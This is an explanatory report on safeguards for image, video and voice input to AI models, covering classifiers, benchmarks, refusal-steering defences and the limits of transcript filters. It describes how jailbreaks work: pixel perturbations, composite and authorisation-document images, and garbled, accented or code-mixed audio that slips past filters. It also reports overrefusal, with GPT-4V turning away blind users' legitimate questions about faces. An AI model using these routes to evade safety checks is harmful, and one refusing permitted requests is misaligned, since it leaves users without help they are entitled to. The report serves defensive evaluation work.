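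Such a classifier can only find what its categories describe, and a lot of harm isn't visible in the picture. A user could send the same photograph of a kitchen knife to ask about sharpening it or about hurting someone. Symbols cause a similar problem. OpenAI's outside testers found that GPT-4V recognised the Templar Cross and its history but missed that hate groups in the United States have adopted it. They also found that the model usually refused when a user named a well-known hate group, but sometimes didn't when the user showed a lesser-known group's symbol. These were failures of the main model, but a classifier trained on the visible content of pictures would have the same gap.

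Published tests of image classifiers can be small. According to Google's *ShieldGemma model card*, the internal test set for ShieldGemma 2, an open image classifier, has about 500 synthetic examples for each harm policy. Even if all 500 broke the policy and the classifier caught every one, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, because zero failures in *n* trials is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to roughly 3/*n* (the rule of three). Synthetic pictures may also be easier or harder to classify than the ones people upload.

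Checking images for unusual statistics takes less computation than analyzing their content, but Chen and colleagues couldn't make a usable filter from the two measures they tried. Attack images often look odd, and some consist of many crowded tiles. The researchers measured the entropy of the tiles in their composites, which is higher when pixel values are more varied, and the tiles' file size after JPEG compression. Neither measure reliably separated the attack tiles from ordinary photographs of the same size, and combining them didn't help enough.

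### The picture and the question together

Suppose someone asks how to invite a musical friend to play a piano duet "with both hands" and attaches a photograph which suggests that the friend may not have the use of both. The question is kind and the photograph is harmless, but an ordinary cheerful answer would be hurtful. Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026) use this example, from a benchmark called SIUO, in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They use the term cross-modal safety drift for the general problem, in which a harmless typed question takes on a harmful meaning from the picture next to it. Sometimes the picture is plainly unsafe by itself, and sometimes, as in the piano example, it is harmless too.

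The piano case, like the birthday cake in the cupboard, requires checking both parts together, but they may arrive in different messages. A user can upload a photograph, talk about something else for ten minutes and then ask the question that makes the photograph matter. A joint check therefore has to keep earlier pictures in its input, much as Anthropic's exchange classifier checks the answer together with the prompt. This adds computation at every turn, and a long conversation may contain dozens of pictures.

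OpenAI had already named this class of request as a priority in 2023. Its main remedy was to train the model itself.

### What OpenAI trained GPT-4V to refuse

OpenAI started from its existing written examples of requests to refuse. GPT-4 picked out the most harmful phrases in each one, and OpenAI replaced them with pictures from the web that had the same meaning. Human reviewers removed the poor substitutions. OpenAI then trained the model to refuse the versions that mixed text and pictures as it would the written ones.

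After this training, GPT-4V refused 97.2% of requests for illicit advice. It refused every request for an "ungrounded inference", OpenAI's term for a conclusion about a person that the picture can't support, such as one about their personality. It also refused more than 98% of requests to identify people from photographs.

The 97.2% is probably best read as performance on requests in which a picture stands in for a word, because OpenAI used the same kind of substitution to write the tests as to write the training examples. The original sentence behind such a request was already dangerous, so a model can recover the danger by working out the missing word, but the piano question has no missing word. OpenAI also had trouble with the style of refusals. When it counted only short, plain refusals as correct, the rate on illicit advice rose from 44.4% to 72.2% after training, which left more than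 a quarter in the wrong style.

GPT-4V's refusals to discuss people in pictures were a particular problem for blind users. Be My Eyes, an organisation that makes tools for blind people, was testing the model for describing photographs, and by September 2023 its 16,000 testers were requesting about 25,000 descriptions a day. Many of them wanted to know what people's faces looked like, including their own and those of friends and relatives. By default, GPT-4V refused questions about identity and about traits such as age and race. OpenAI said it was designing a way for Be My Eyes to describe faces without naming anyone. The GPT-4V system card doesn't report how often the model refused legitimate questions about pictures, so we can't tell from it how many other users had the same problem.

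OpenAI did not focus its image tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons because it judged that image input did not meaningfully change what the model could do there. That is a reasonable view of the model's knowledge in 2023, but it doesn't settle whether the model would refuse as reliably when the request came as an image. Kumar and colleagues later found some of their worst results in other models on requests of this kind.

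### What in a picture weakens a refusal

By late 2023, researchers had shown two general ways of using an image to get a harmful answer from a model that refused the typed request. They could put the harmful text in an image or slightly change the image's pixels.

The pixel method has a simple formal description, which Jain and colleagues set out. The attacker adds a change δ to a picture *X* and searches for the δ that makes a harmful answer most likely, subject to

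‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where ε is small. If the norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, no value moves by more than ε, and a person looking at the picture may notice nothing. The weakness comes partly from the encoder. Developers often start with an encoder that someone has already trained on images alone, and it brings with it the errors that image classifiers make on inputs of this kind. None of the checks described so far is a good defence, because the picture has no writing in it and looks innocent. The search for δ usually requires access to the model's internal numbers, however, so it is mainly a problem for models whose weights anyone can download.

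Work in 2024 added more evidence but left the cause unclear. Chen and colleagues report that one method, which placed harmful content in pictures, raised the rate of harmful answers by 20 to 40 points across several models. The method also changed the typed wording, so nobody could tell how much the picture contributed. A benchmark from the same year showed that pictures related to a harmful request made models less safe, but it used only one picture per request, and the pictures' subject, detail and origin all varied together.

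To separate these properties, Chen and colleagues kept the harmful instruction identical, byte for byte, while they changed the image. They first checked that the image mattered. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 1.3% of the bare requests, to none when an unrelated harmless picture came with them, and to 28.4% when the picture was an attack composite. So, at least for GPT-4o, merely attaching a picture did not make harmful answers more likely.

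The remaining evidence is weaker. In one comparison, the researchers replaced the scenes in the composites with ones unrelated to the request, while holding measured detail, file size, number of tiles and origin fixed. This lowered the success rate by 12 points on Qwen3-VL-8B (95% interval 6 to 17) but had no significant effect on the other four models. Increasing the number of distinct background regions from one to nine made no detectable difference on either model tested. A difference in layout between two versions of the same composite was associated with a 19-point gap on Gemma 3 4B, although layout was not one of the properties under study.

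Chen and colleagues cleanly isolated only one cause, on one model. Their result is still a useful corrective, because earlier papers had offered confident and conflicting explanations of why their images worked, and the accidental 19 points were more than the isolated effect.

MMJailBench is broader and less finely controlled, and here it points the same way. Wang and colleagues crossed 272 harmful aims with six ways of framing the request, five kinds of relevant picture and the two ways of delivering the instruction. They also ran versions with irrelevant pictures or none:

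| Picture sent with the request | Harmful answers (%) | Change from no picture (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8 | – |
| Nature scene | 35.5 | +0.7 |
| Random noise | 35.5 | +0.8 |
| Blank | 37.0 | +2.2 |
| Dangerous context | 43.2 | +8.5 |
| Professional role | 43.6 | +8.8 |
| Scene of the task | 44.9 | +10.1 |
| Identity credential | 45.2 | +10.5 |
| Authorisation document | 47.7 | +13.0 |

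Pictures unrelated to the request added about two points or less, while relevant ones added 8 to 13. Pictures that seemed to show the user had permission added the most. A model can't verify a photograph of an authorisation letter any more than a typed claim to be authorised, so a developer could reasonably train models to give such documents no weight in dangerous subjects.

The wording mattered far more than the picture. The gap between the most and least successful framings was over 40 points. This suggests that a developer with limited resources would prevent more harmful answers by improving resistance to ordinary text jailbreaks than by any inspection of the pictures.

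Models also differed widely. Across all conditions, GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 2.2% of requests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 9.0%, Gemini 3 Flash to 30.5% and GLM-4.6V to 78.4%. GPT-5 was also the judge, so its own score calls for some caution. Still, the results for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, suggest that image input doesn't inherently make a model unsafe.

### Moving a refusal signal from text to pictures

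In a pilot test by Xiao and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B responded safely 98.3% of the time when the hazard was in the text, but 53.3% of the time when it was in the picture.

They read 200 of its failures, half from SIUO and half from VLSBench, Hu and colleagues' benchmark, whose questions are meant not to give the danger away. The model seemed to miss the danger in the picture in 37% of the failures, and in the other 63% it noticed the danger but answered anyway. When asked about swapping the parts of "this mechanical item", for instance, it correctly identified a firearm and then offered general advice. Better image recognition would not fix most of these failures, which fits Hu and colleagues' finding that models also missed such dangers when a caption replaced the picture.

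Xiao and colleagues then measured attention in the model's refusal-related layers. Explicitly harmful words received 16.2% of the attention given to the text, while the harmful parts of a picture received 3.0% of the attention given to the image. The comparison is rough, because a picture becomes many more tokens than a short question does and the harmful object may take up only a few of them. A more persuasive test paired an explicit question with an innocent-sounding one, keeping the unsafe picture and the underlying aim the same. The two questions produced similar internal states except along the direction linked to refusal, where they were far apart.

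The proposed repair is to add the missing signal. Xiao and colleagues calculate it at each layer as a difference of averages, as Foo and Lee did, but compare harmful written requests that the model refuses with risky picture-and-question pairs that it fails to refuse:

*v* = mean(harmful text) − mean(risky pairs)

Adding *v* to the activations raises the tendency to refuse, but it can do so for harmless questions too, as D'Incà and colleagues found with their own refusal direction. The team therefore chooses the layer with the largest value of

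*G* = (rise in refusal on risky pairs) − (rise in refusal on harmless pairs)

In Qwen3-VL-8B this was layer 16, just before the layers that carry out refusals. The paper's interpretation is that a vector added there makes the model more alert to danger and leaves later layers to decide whether to refuse, but a high *G* doesn't rule out a less interesting effect.

They then train *v* while keeping the model frozen. The training objective keeps the vector's effect on risky pairs at least as strong as it was at the start. On harmless pairs, it penalises any change in the later layers and any change in the distribution of output words, the latter measured by KL divergence. The system adds the resulting single vector at one layer each time the model runs.

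Its effect on the share of unsafe answers was large but uneven:

| Model | SIUO: both parts harmless alone (%) | VLSBench: harmless text, unsafe picture (%) | HoliSafe: harmless text, unsafe picture (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 46.7 → 19.8 | 34.1 → 1.5 | 92.5 → 64.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 68.9 → 23.4 | 69.4 → 3.0 | 96.7 → 64.6 |
| InternVL2-8B | 61.7 → 41.3 | 76.4 → 15.5 | 92.2 → 59.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 70.1 → 31.1 | 89.2 → 11.7 | 99.8 → 90.7 |

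The VLSBench results overstate how well the method works on new data, because its vector was learned from 300 VLSBench examples. On HoliSafe, which has the same kind of request but was not used to learn the vector, the four models still gave unsafe answers 59% to 91% of the time. Results on SIUO, which was also not used, fall between those on VLSBench and HoliSafe. The method beat four rival defences in all of these tests, even where its unsafe-answer rates were high.

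Training took about 30 minutes on four Nvidia A100 chips and used 517 examples. General ability barely changed. On MME, a test of image understanding, Qwen3-VL-8B went from 2390 to 2389 and Gemma 3 12B from 2111 to 2084. Scores on a third test, MM-Vet, also held steady, but the harmless training examples came from that test. The share of Qwen3-VL-8B's SIUO answers that were both safe and helpful rose from 38.2% to 69.9%, so the model was not just refusing everything.

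The trade-off is clearest in Gemma. Before training, the vector cut unsafe SIUO answers to 11.4% but also lowered the MM-Vet score from 62.8 to 56.0. Training recovered nearly all of the lost ability but raised unsafe answers to 23.4%.

None of the general tests focuses on harmless questions about alarming pictures, such as a nurse's question about a wound or a cook's question about a knife, where a more cautious model would be most likely to refuse wrongly. The method also requires a model that already refuses harmful text reliably, and access to that model's activations, so outside users of a closed model could not apply it themselves.

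### Why video is harder

A ten-minute clip at 30 frames a second has 18,000 frames. Processing all of them would take a lot of computation, so a system usually samples some and misses anything that appears only between samples. This matters less if the model never receives those frames either. But if the safety check and the model sample different frames, the model may process something the check missed, so it is safer to give both the same frames.

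Checking each frame separately also multiplies false alarms. Say that an image classifier wrongly flags one harmless picture in 1,000, and that the system checks one frame per second, or 600 for the clip. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false flag would be

1 − 0.999<sup>600</sup> ≈ 45%

Neighbouring frames look alike, so in practice errors cluster and the true figure would be lower, though still far above 0.1%. A developer can require several flagged frames before blocking a clip, but then brief violations get through.

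Even a perfect classifier of single frames would miss meaning that depends on their order. If a man leaves a suitcase on a station platform and a woman picks it up, any one frame shows a person with a suitcase but not whose it was. Order can also affect a model's answers when it shouldn't. When testers showed GPT-4V several state flags and asked which state to move to, it favoured whichever flag came first.

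A video's audio needs its own check, because a narrator can describe something dangerous over footage of an empty room. Sound and picture can also combine in the way the piano question and its photograph did.

Only 4 of the 65 studies that Jain and colleagues tabulated are specifically about video. *Breaking Multimodal LLM Safety via Video-Driven Prompting* (Wang, He and colleagues, CVPR 2026) is one of the few papers to compare video directly with still images. In its results for 2,000 harmful requests, two open models, Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL, refused the same content less often as video than as a still image. The models' internal representations of safe and unsafe videos were also closer together than those of safe and unsafe images, which would make the videos harder to tell apart. The researchers suspect that video has had less safety training because there is less data and the training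 is harder. They found that a system prompt written with video in mind made models more resistant, which is an easy improvement if it holds up against attackers who know about it.

### What Google reports about image inputs

Customers would expect a developer's model card to show how safe the model is with pictures. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, from February 2026, gives a single number for "Image to Text Safety", −0.33%, which is the change from Gemini 3.0 Pro on an automated test of Google's safety policies.

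Even the direction of the change has to be inferred. The corresponding figures for text and for multiple languages are +0.10% and +0.11%, and Google labels both "non-egregious". That suggests a plus sign means more violations and a minus sign fewer, in which case Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better than its predecessor on pictures. But the change means little without a starting rate. A fall from 0.50% to 0.17% would remove two thirds of the violations, while a fall from 20.00% to 19.67% would remove less than 2% of them.

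Wang, Huang and colleagues report an absolute rate of 30.5% for Gemini 3 Flash, but it can't serve as the missing baseline because it is for a smaller model in the same family. It also comes from requests written to defeat refusals, whereas Google describes its test only as an automated evaluation of its content policies. Google has released several models since then, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists a card for Gemini 4 Argon updated in October 2026. A buyer comparing Gemini 3.1 Pro with another company's model would need the actual violation rate and the number and kind of pictures in the test.

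## Checking speech through a written transcript

Speech is much easier to turn into text than a photograph is, so a developer can reuse an existing text classifier for voice with little extra work. A speech recognition model transcribes what the user and the main model say, and the classifier checks the transcripts. The developer doesn't need a new policy or labelled recordings. OpenAI chose this method for GPT-4o's voice in 2024.

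### GPT-4o's rules

OpenAI ran its existing moderation classifier over speech transcripts. For certain high-severity categories, it checked both the user's speech and the model's, and blocked the output if either broke the policy. For erotic and violent speech, it checked only the user's side.

The violence rule checks only the prompt, so it would not stop GPT-4o from beginning a violent scene in response to a nonviolent request for the next chapter of a story. The output check would block the scene only if it fell into a high-severity category.

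OpenAI also describes the erotic and violent rule in two ways. In one passage the filter blocks prompts that contain erotic or violent language, and in another it blocks prompts that request erotic or violent content. The difference matters to someone who tells the assistant about being attacked, since they use violent language without requesting violent content.

Most of OpenAI's voice tests also graded transcripts, so, like the filter, they would have missed harm that lay only in how an answer sounded. The exception was voice imitation, where OpenAI evaluated the audio itself.

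### When the filter and the model get different messages

In a cascaded pipeline, the language model and the filter both use the speech recogniser's transcript, so an error that garbles a request affects both. An omni-model processes the audio directly, so a transcription error affects only the filter. The model may then interpret a dangerous request correctly while the filter checks meaningless text.

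OpenAI's Realtime API lets other companies build voice applications on its models. *Server events*, an OpenAI reference page for the API, says developers should treat the transcript as guidance "rather than precisely what the model heard". A separate model does the transcription, which is off by default.

In an insurance call described in OpenAI's *Transcribing User Audio with a Separate Realtime Request* (2025), the transcript had the caller saying "I had otoo accident", but the voice model replied correctly about an auto accident. This error was harmless, but a request for something dangerous could also be mistranscribed while the voice model understands it. The document describes the transcripts that OpenAI supplies to developers, and OpenAI's own safety filter may use better ones.

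One remedy is to have the voice model itself transcribe the speech in a separate request. In OpenAI's examples, this cost 3 to 5 times as much as ordinary transcription when the model received only the latest turn, and 16 to 22 times as much when it received the whole conversation. It should make mismatches less common but can't rule them out, because the model runs a second time with different instructions and may not interpret the speech as it did when it answered.

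### What a transcript drops or garbles

Researchers usually measure transcription quality by word error rate:

WER = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

*S* is the number of words the recogniser replaced with a different word, *D* the number it left out, *I* the number it added, and *N* the number the speaker said. If the insurance caller said "I had an auto accident", the recogniser left out one of the five words and replaced another, so the word error rate is 40%.

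Noise and room acoustics raise the word error rate. *VoiceSHIELD-Small* (2026), which argues for classifying the sound directly, puts the usual rate on noisy speech at 8% to 12%. In *Multilingual and Multi-Accent Jailbreaking of Audio LLMs* (2025), the speech recogniser Whisper-large-v3 averaged 13.1% on accented recordings with an added echo and 74.4% on those with heavy reverberation. At the higher rate, about three quarters of the words are wrong, so a filter reading the transcript is in effect checking a different request.

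A low error rate is not always reassuring, because it gives every word the same weight. In a 20-word request, mishearing "please" counts as a 5% error, the same as mishearing the name of a toxin. Speech recognisers are also known to struggle with rare names, which are common in chemistry and biology. In *Realtime transcription*, OpenAI tells developers to keep checking names, numbers and medication names by hand, even after giving the recogniser a list of words to expect.

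The speech recogniser could make more mistakes with some accents than with others. If it does, the filter will probably miss more harmful requests from people with those accents, and may wrongly block more of their legitimate ones. OpenAI tested GPT-4o with 27 English voices and found no overall difference in refusals, but the test measured the model's behaviour, not the quality of the transcripts.

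Other people's voices also cause errors. A phone on a kitchen table may pick up its owner, a child and a radio play, and a transcript that doesn't separate the speakers could attribute threats from the play to the owner. In *AudioGuard*, Kang, Fang and Li (2026) mixed background noise into test recordings at random points. The accuracy of their safety system, which relies partly on a transcript, fell from 83.2% to 79.3%.

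A written transcript loses most of the speaker's tone. To find out whether models respond to tone, Ivry and Watanabe (2026), in *LALM-as-a-Judge*, scrambled recordings so that the words were unintelligible but the rhythm and loudness remained. Some audio models' safety judgements still shifted, so the sound carries information that a transcript loses, but the shift did not reliably improve the judgements.

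A transcript leaves out sounds that aren't words, such as a scream or a gunshot. For GPT-4o, OpenAI adapted its text filters for voice and built separate filters to detect music in the output. A transcript also leaves out the speaker's voice, and sexual content in a child's voice is a severe violation even if a policy would permit the same words from an adult.

Filters also do worse in languages other than English. Kang and colleagues trained a transcript classifier on English examples only and tested it in 17 languages. They report F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall:

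| Language | Before training | After training on English |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.657 | 0.862 |
| French | 0.547 | 0.692 |
| Chinese | 0.462 | 0.621 |
| Hindi | 0.415 | 0.562 |

The classifier improved in every language, which helps developers who have labelled examples only in English. But the gap between English and Hindi grew from 0.24 to 0.30. Some of the gap may come from the test, whose non-English items were machine-translated.

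### How much a few garbled clips matter

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a filter catches 95% of harmful clips when the transcript is correct and 30% when it is garbled, and that a tenth of clips are garbled. Its overall recall is

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 30% = 88.5%

That figure is an average over people who don't choose how their recordings sound. Against someone whose clips are always garbled, the filter's recall is 30%. If the attempts were independent, that person would get at least one request past the filter in three tries about 97% of the time.

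The main model's own refusals should catch some of what the filter misses, but not if bad audio weakens both. Say that the model refuses 95% of harmful requests in clean clips and 60% in garbled ones. On average the filter misses 11.5% of requests and the model fails to refuse 8.5%. Multiplying the two averages suggests that about 1% get past both. The correct calculation treats the clean and garbled clips separately:

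0.9 × 5% × 5% + 0.1 × 70% × 40% ≈ 3.0%

That is three times as many, and more than 90% of them come from the garbled clips. A developer who tests each layer alone and multiplies the averages would badly overestimate the protection.

Ivry and Watanabe's main experiment suggests that very few errors can weaken a filter. They began with 100 harmless spoken dialogues and replaced one turn at a time with an unsafe version, which GPT-4o wrote and a synthetic voice read aloud. Covering eight kinds of harm at five levels of severity produced 24,000 dialogues. Human raters flagged about 97% of a sample of these, but also 15% of the harmless originals.

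Language models then scored each dialogue from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). Ivry and Watanabe defined sensitivity as the drop in average score from the harmless originals, measured at the severity level where the drop was smallest. Llama 3.1 8B, a text-only model, had a sensitivity of 0.457 on correct transcripts, 0.282 on transcripts from the large version of Whisper, and 0.288 on those from the smaller "base" version.

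Those transcripts were good by the usual measure, word error rate, which on the unsafe turns was 1.95% for the large version of Whisper and 5.27% for the base version. The researchers' explanation is that only a few words in a dialogue reveal the danger, so a recogniser can lose them and still get nearly everything else right. That fits with the base version doing no worse despite making more than twice as many errors.

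Sensitivity is not recall, so how many more dialogues a filter misses when sensitivity falls from 0.457 to 0.282 depends on where the developer sets the threshold. If harmless dialogues averaged 0.9, for example, and the filter blocked anything under 0.5, it would block a dialogue that scored 0.457 below that average and let through one that scored 0.282 below it.

### Measured failures on altered and mixed speech

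OpenAI reported anecdotal signs of weaker safety in GPT-4o when recordings were poor, noisy or had echo, and when people interrupted the model, intentionally or not, while it was speaking. OpenAI gave no rates, and listed the problem among risks whose mitigations were "nascent or still in development".

Kumar and colleagues published rates, including a 25% attack success rate for technical queries that they had simply converted to audio. That figure is based on the models' answers, so it doesn't show what a transcript filter alone would have caught.

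*Multilingual and Multi-Accent Jailbreaking of Audio LLMs*, a 2025 study of accented speech, comes closer to the invented example. The alterations that produced the most transcription errors also tended to produce the most successful jailbreaks. If that pattern holds more widely, a transcript filter is weakest against the audio most likely to jailbreak the main model. All the models in the study contain Whisper-large-v3, so a filter that also relied on Whisper could easily share their weaknesses. A different speech recogniser might provide a more independent check, though the study did not test one.

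Poor audio isn't the only cause of failure. *SpeechJBB* (2026) tested audio models on speech that mixes languages and found that their safety dropped substantially. Models with strong speech recognition were among the easiest to jailbreak, so better comprehension evidently doesn't lead to better refusals.

Jailbreaks written as text and played through a clear synthetic voice are probably the easiest for a transcript filter to catch. Chen and colleagues found that such recordings work fairly well against omni-models, but a good speech recogniser should recover nearly all of the original wording, so the text classifier can treat them like typed jailbreaks. It will still miss any jailbreak that it would miss in writing.

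### Transcripts compared with models that process the sound

Transcripts have practical advantages that accuracy figures don't measure. A reviewer can read one much faster than they can listen to the recording, search thousands for a phrase, and quote the offending line when a user appeals. A developer who changes a written policy can apply the change to both typed and spoken conversations. Text examples are also easier to get. Kang and colleagues point out that training a single audio model to judge everything would take a large collection of recordings labeled for both sound and meaning, which is expensive to assemble.

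They also ran the most direct comparison available, between a transcript classifier and audio models. The classifier, TextGuard, is a small version of Google's Gemma 3 that they trained on policy examples, and it reads transcripts produced by Whisper-large-v3. The audio models received the recordings themselves and a written instruction to judge them. The table gives the percentage of recordings that each system correctly classified as safe or unsafe, based only on what was said.

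| Test set | TextGuard (transcript) | Gemini 3 (audio) | GPT-Audio (audio) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioSafetyBench, speech | 93.6 | 93.4 | 84.6 |
| AudioSafetyBench, generated voices | 95.9 | 90.2 | 87.6 |
| Nemotron Content Safety Audio | 86.2 | 72.3 | 60.5 |
| Jailbreak-AudioBench | 89.5 | 90.2 | 90.3 |
| Omni-SafetyBench, audio | 84.9 | 84.9 | 91.6 |
| AdvWave | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.8 |

On this evidence, a transcript filter is about as good as a large audio model at judging what someone said. But the comparison favours TextGuard, because Kang and colleagues trained it on their list of policy categories and gave the audio models only a prompt. They also created the benchmark, AudioSafetyBench. On two of the four outside test sets, TextGuard scored below at least one of these audio models. A fairer test would train an audio model on the same examples.

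The benchmark's unsafe recordings were all ones that off-the-shelf transcript filters had missed, yet TextGuard classified 93.6% of the speech set correctly. So the transcripts contained the information needed to spot most of those violations, and the older filters probably missed them because their developers had trained them on different policies.

The transcript filter caught every recording in AdvWave, a collection of attacks in which researchers altered the sound wave to defeat audio models. Using a separate recogniser can help because a sound that confuses one network won't necessarily confuse another. But if AdvWave includes no harmless recordings, a filter that flagged everything would also score 100%.

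Ivry and Watanabe's results suggest the same thing. Llama's sensitivity with Whisper's transcripts was 0.282. Audio Flamingo 3, the best of three open audio models, scored about the same (0.280) with both the recording and a correct transcript. It did no better with both than with the transcript alone, and much worse with the recording alone (0.154). MERaLiON, by contrast, was most sensitive when it received only audio.

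Audio helped more with some kinds of harm. Ivry and Watanabe also checked whether the models gave worse scores to more severe content. On hate speech, the models ordered about 71% of pairs of severity levels correctly with audio and transcript together, and about 54% with the transcript alone. On deception, the figures were 76% and 61%. It seems plausible that tone would matter in these categories. The ranking of the audio models is shaky, because Qwen2-Audio's sensitivity with correct transcripts is 0.229 in the main results but −0.015 in a second set of results in the same paper.

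Transcripts don't help when the harm depends on the speaker or on a sound without words. Kang and colleagues also tested such cases, counting an answer as correct only if the system identified both the voice and the unsafe content. Gemini 3 scored 35.7%, GPT-Audio 28.9%, and AudioGuard, their full system, 83.2%. AudioGuard runs TextGuard on the transcript and a small classifier on the sound, then combines the two with rules. For example, a rule might block a recording only if the scores for a child's voice and for sexual content both exceed a threshold.

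The size of that lead is doubtful for two reasons. The audio models were asked to name any celebrity who was speaking, but OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse to identify people by voice. If GPT-Audio had similar training, some of its failures may have been refusals to name the speaker. Some of the published figures also can't be right. On the generated voices, AudioGuard is listed as correct about both the sound and the content 89.0% of the time, but its sound classifier alone is listed as correct only 79.0% of the time, which is impossible because getting both right includes getting the sound right.

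Training TextGuard on imperfect transcripts raised its accuracy on the speech set from 90.2% to 93.6%, removing about a third of its errors. The transcripts were made by passing written training examples through a speech synthesiser and then a recogniser, so the method needed no new labelled recordings. This modest gain is probably the paper's most useful result for a developer who already has a transcript filter.

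## Checking a live voice conversation

Developers also have very little time to check speech. The system can't retract a word once the user has heard it, but if it delays a sentence by half a second while a classifier examines it, someone on a call will notice the silence. The same delay would go unnoticed in a chatbot's written answer.

OpenAI has published system cards for two generations of live voice models, GPT-4o in 2024 and GPT-Live in 2026, and the company's safeguards changed a good deal between them.

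### How little time a check has

GPT-4o can begin answering speech in as little as 232 milliseconds and takes 320 on average, which OpenAI compares to human response time in conversation. That average is less time than an English speaker takes to say one word at roughly 150 words a minute. A check on the request has to finish within that time, delay the reply, or run while the model is already talking.

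Checking the model's answer is harder because the system needs some speech to check. Suppose it checks the speech in one-second pieces and takes 0.3 seconds to judge each piece (both numbers are invented). If it plays the speech as the model produces it and a piece starts with a forbidden word, the user hears 1.3 seconds of speech, or about three words, before the system can react. Holding the audio back for 1.3 seconds would prevent this, but it would raise the average response time from 0.32 to 1.62 seconds.

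Shorter pieces reduce the delay but give the classifier less context. If a piece ends after "You can kill", the classifier doesn't yet have the words "the mould with vinegar".

If a model generates speech faster than it plays, the check can run on audio the user hasn't heard yet. This helps with long explanations but does little for the first second of an answer. It probably also does little for a model that listens while it talks, since there isn't much point in generating ten seconds of speech when the user may interrupt after two.

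Cutting off a spoken answer partway works well for a long set of dangerous instructions, because the first few words are nearly useless on their own. But a few words of abuse, or in an imitation of someone's daughter's voice, may do the damage before the safeguard stops the answer.

### Keeping the model in its own voice

GPT-4o could imitate a voice from a short clip, so OpenAI allowed it to speak only in preset voices created with voice actors. During post-training, the example answers used whichever preset voice the system message specified, so the model learned to stay in that voice. As the model spoke, a separate classifier compared its output with the chosen voice. If they didn't match, the system blocked the output and ended the conversation.

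Detecting an unauthorised voice is much easier than most safety classification, because the classifier needs to recognise only the permitted voice, not those of celebrities or the user's mother. A classifier for harmful speech has no equivalent list of permitted sentences.

In OpenAI's internal tests, the classifier had a recall of 1.0 in both English and other languages, and a precision of 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages. The test clips included other preset voices, voices the model had copied from the prompt, and various human recordings. OpenAI claims to catch every "meaningful" deviation, but it doesn't say how far a voice must drift to count as one or how many clips it tested.

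The precision figures are a poor guide to how many innocent users lost their calls, because that also depends on how common deviations were in the test. If half of the test conversations had contained a deviation, a precision of 0.96 would mean that the system wrongly ended about 4% of the normal ones, enough to make the product very annoying. If one in twenty-one had, the same precision would mean about 0.2%. OpenAI acknowledged that the classifier disconnected more conversations than necessary when people weren't speaking English.

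Voice matching also doesn't check the words, so speech in a preset voice passes even if it includes a false claim to be calling from the user's bank.

### Risks that text models did not have

Voice imitation was one of several risks that OpenAI identified for GPT-4o's speech. Some of them had a close equivalent in writing and others had none:

| Risk | Equivalent in text | OpenAI's response in 2024 |
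|---|---|---|
| Speaking in a real person's voice | None | Preset voices and an output classifier |
| Identifying someone from their voice | None | Refusal training |
| Guessing traits from how someone sounds | None | Refusals or hedged answers |
| Performing copyrighted songs | Reproducing lyrics | Refusal training, adapted text filters, a music filter and an instruction not to sing |
| Erotic or violent speech | Erotic or violent writing | A check on the transcript of the request |
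| Spoken instructions for a crime | The same instructions in writing | Refusals learned from text, and checks on transcripts |

The training that taught GPT-4o to refuse to identify strangers by voice also made it better at answering the identification requests it should answer. GPT-4o is supposed to answer when the words themselves reveal who said them, so if a stranger reads out "four score and seven years ago", it should name Abraham Lincoln. The share of such requests that it answered rose from 70% to 83%, so it still wrongly refused about one in six.

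OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse some questions about a speaker's traits and hedge its answers to others. It should refuse to judge intelligence, which nobody can determine from a recording, but answer a question about accent with a hedge, such as that the speaker sounds British. Correct behaviour on these requests rose from 60% to 84%. The score combines both kinds of question, so it doesn't show whether the remaining errors were offensive guesses or needless refusals.

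### Removing a feature instead of filtering it

OpenAI applied its bluntest safeguard to music. For the limited alpha release of Advanced Voice Mode, the ChatGPT feature built on GPT-4o's speech, it instructed the model not to sing at all. With this rule, a developer doesn't need a system that can tell a copyrighted song from a folk tune before the first line ends. But the rule also blocks harmless requests, such as a parent asking for a lullaby.

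An instruction not to sing is also a limited safeguard, because the model can still sing and a user may persuade it to. This is presumably one reason for the filter that detects music in the output, though OpenAI published no error rates for it.

Limiting GPT-4o to preset voices also removes a feature. The model could have spoken in a voice a user supplied, which would be valuable to someone losing their own voice to illness, but OpenAI judged the risk of fraud and impersonation too high to offer this to everyone.

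OpenAI considers GPT-Live's cyber risk low partly because the voice models can't run code and have no broad access to tools of their own. This is a sound argument, but it holds only while the models lack those abilities. OpenAI promises to reassess its cyber safeguards before it enables more tools.

A missing feature is not always a safeguard. GPT-Live launched in ChatGPT without video or screen sharing, but OpenAI lists this as a limitation it is working to remove and does not mention safety. The company directs users who want those features to its older voice modes.

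### Harm that no single sentence contains

A classifier that checks each sentence works best when at least one sentence breaks a rule. Two of the risks that worried OpenAI in 2024 can arise without one.

Testers got GPT-4o to repeat false information and produce conspiracy theories, which it could also do in writing, and some feared that an emphatic voice would make these more persuasive. OpenAI tested more generally how persuasive the voice was on more than 3,800 people in US states without competitive Senate races, measuring how far a conversation or an audio clip shifted their hypothetical party preference. Clips in GPT-4o's voice had 78% of the effect of human-recorded clips, and conversations with the model had 65% of the effect of conversations with a person. A week later, GPT-4o's effect had almost disappeared (0.8% for conversations and −0.72% for clips).

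On this evidence, OpenAI rated voice as low risk for persuasion and text as medium risk. The result is reassuring about that model but is weak evidence about later ones, which hold much more natural conversations.

The other was emotional reliance, in which a user comes to depend on the model for companionship. In early testing, people said things to GPT-4o such as "This is our last day together." Neither that sentence nor a kind reply to it breaks a policy. Any harm would build up over weeks, so a check on the live audio is unlikely to catch it. For GPT-Live, OpenAI is adding longer-term measurement after launch.

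### How GPT-Live's checks work

Advanced Voice Mode waits for the user to stop speaking, so the system has a complete request to check, if only briefly. GPT-Live processes incoming speech while it generates its own. According to OpenAI, it decides many times a second whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or use a tool.

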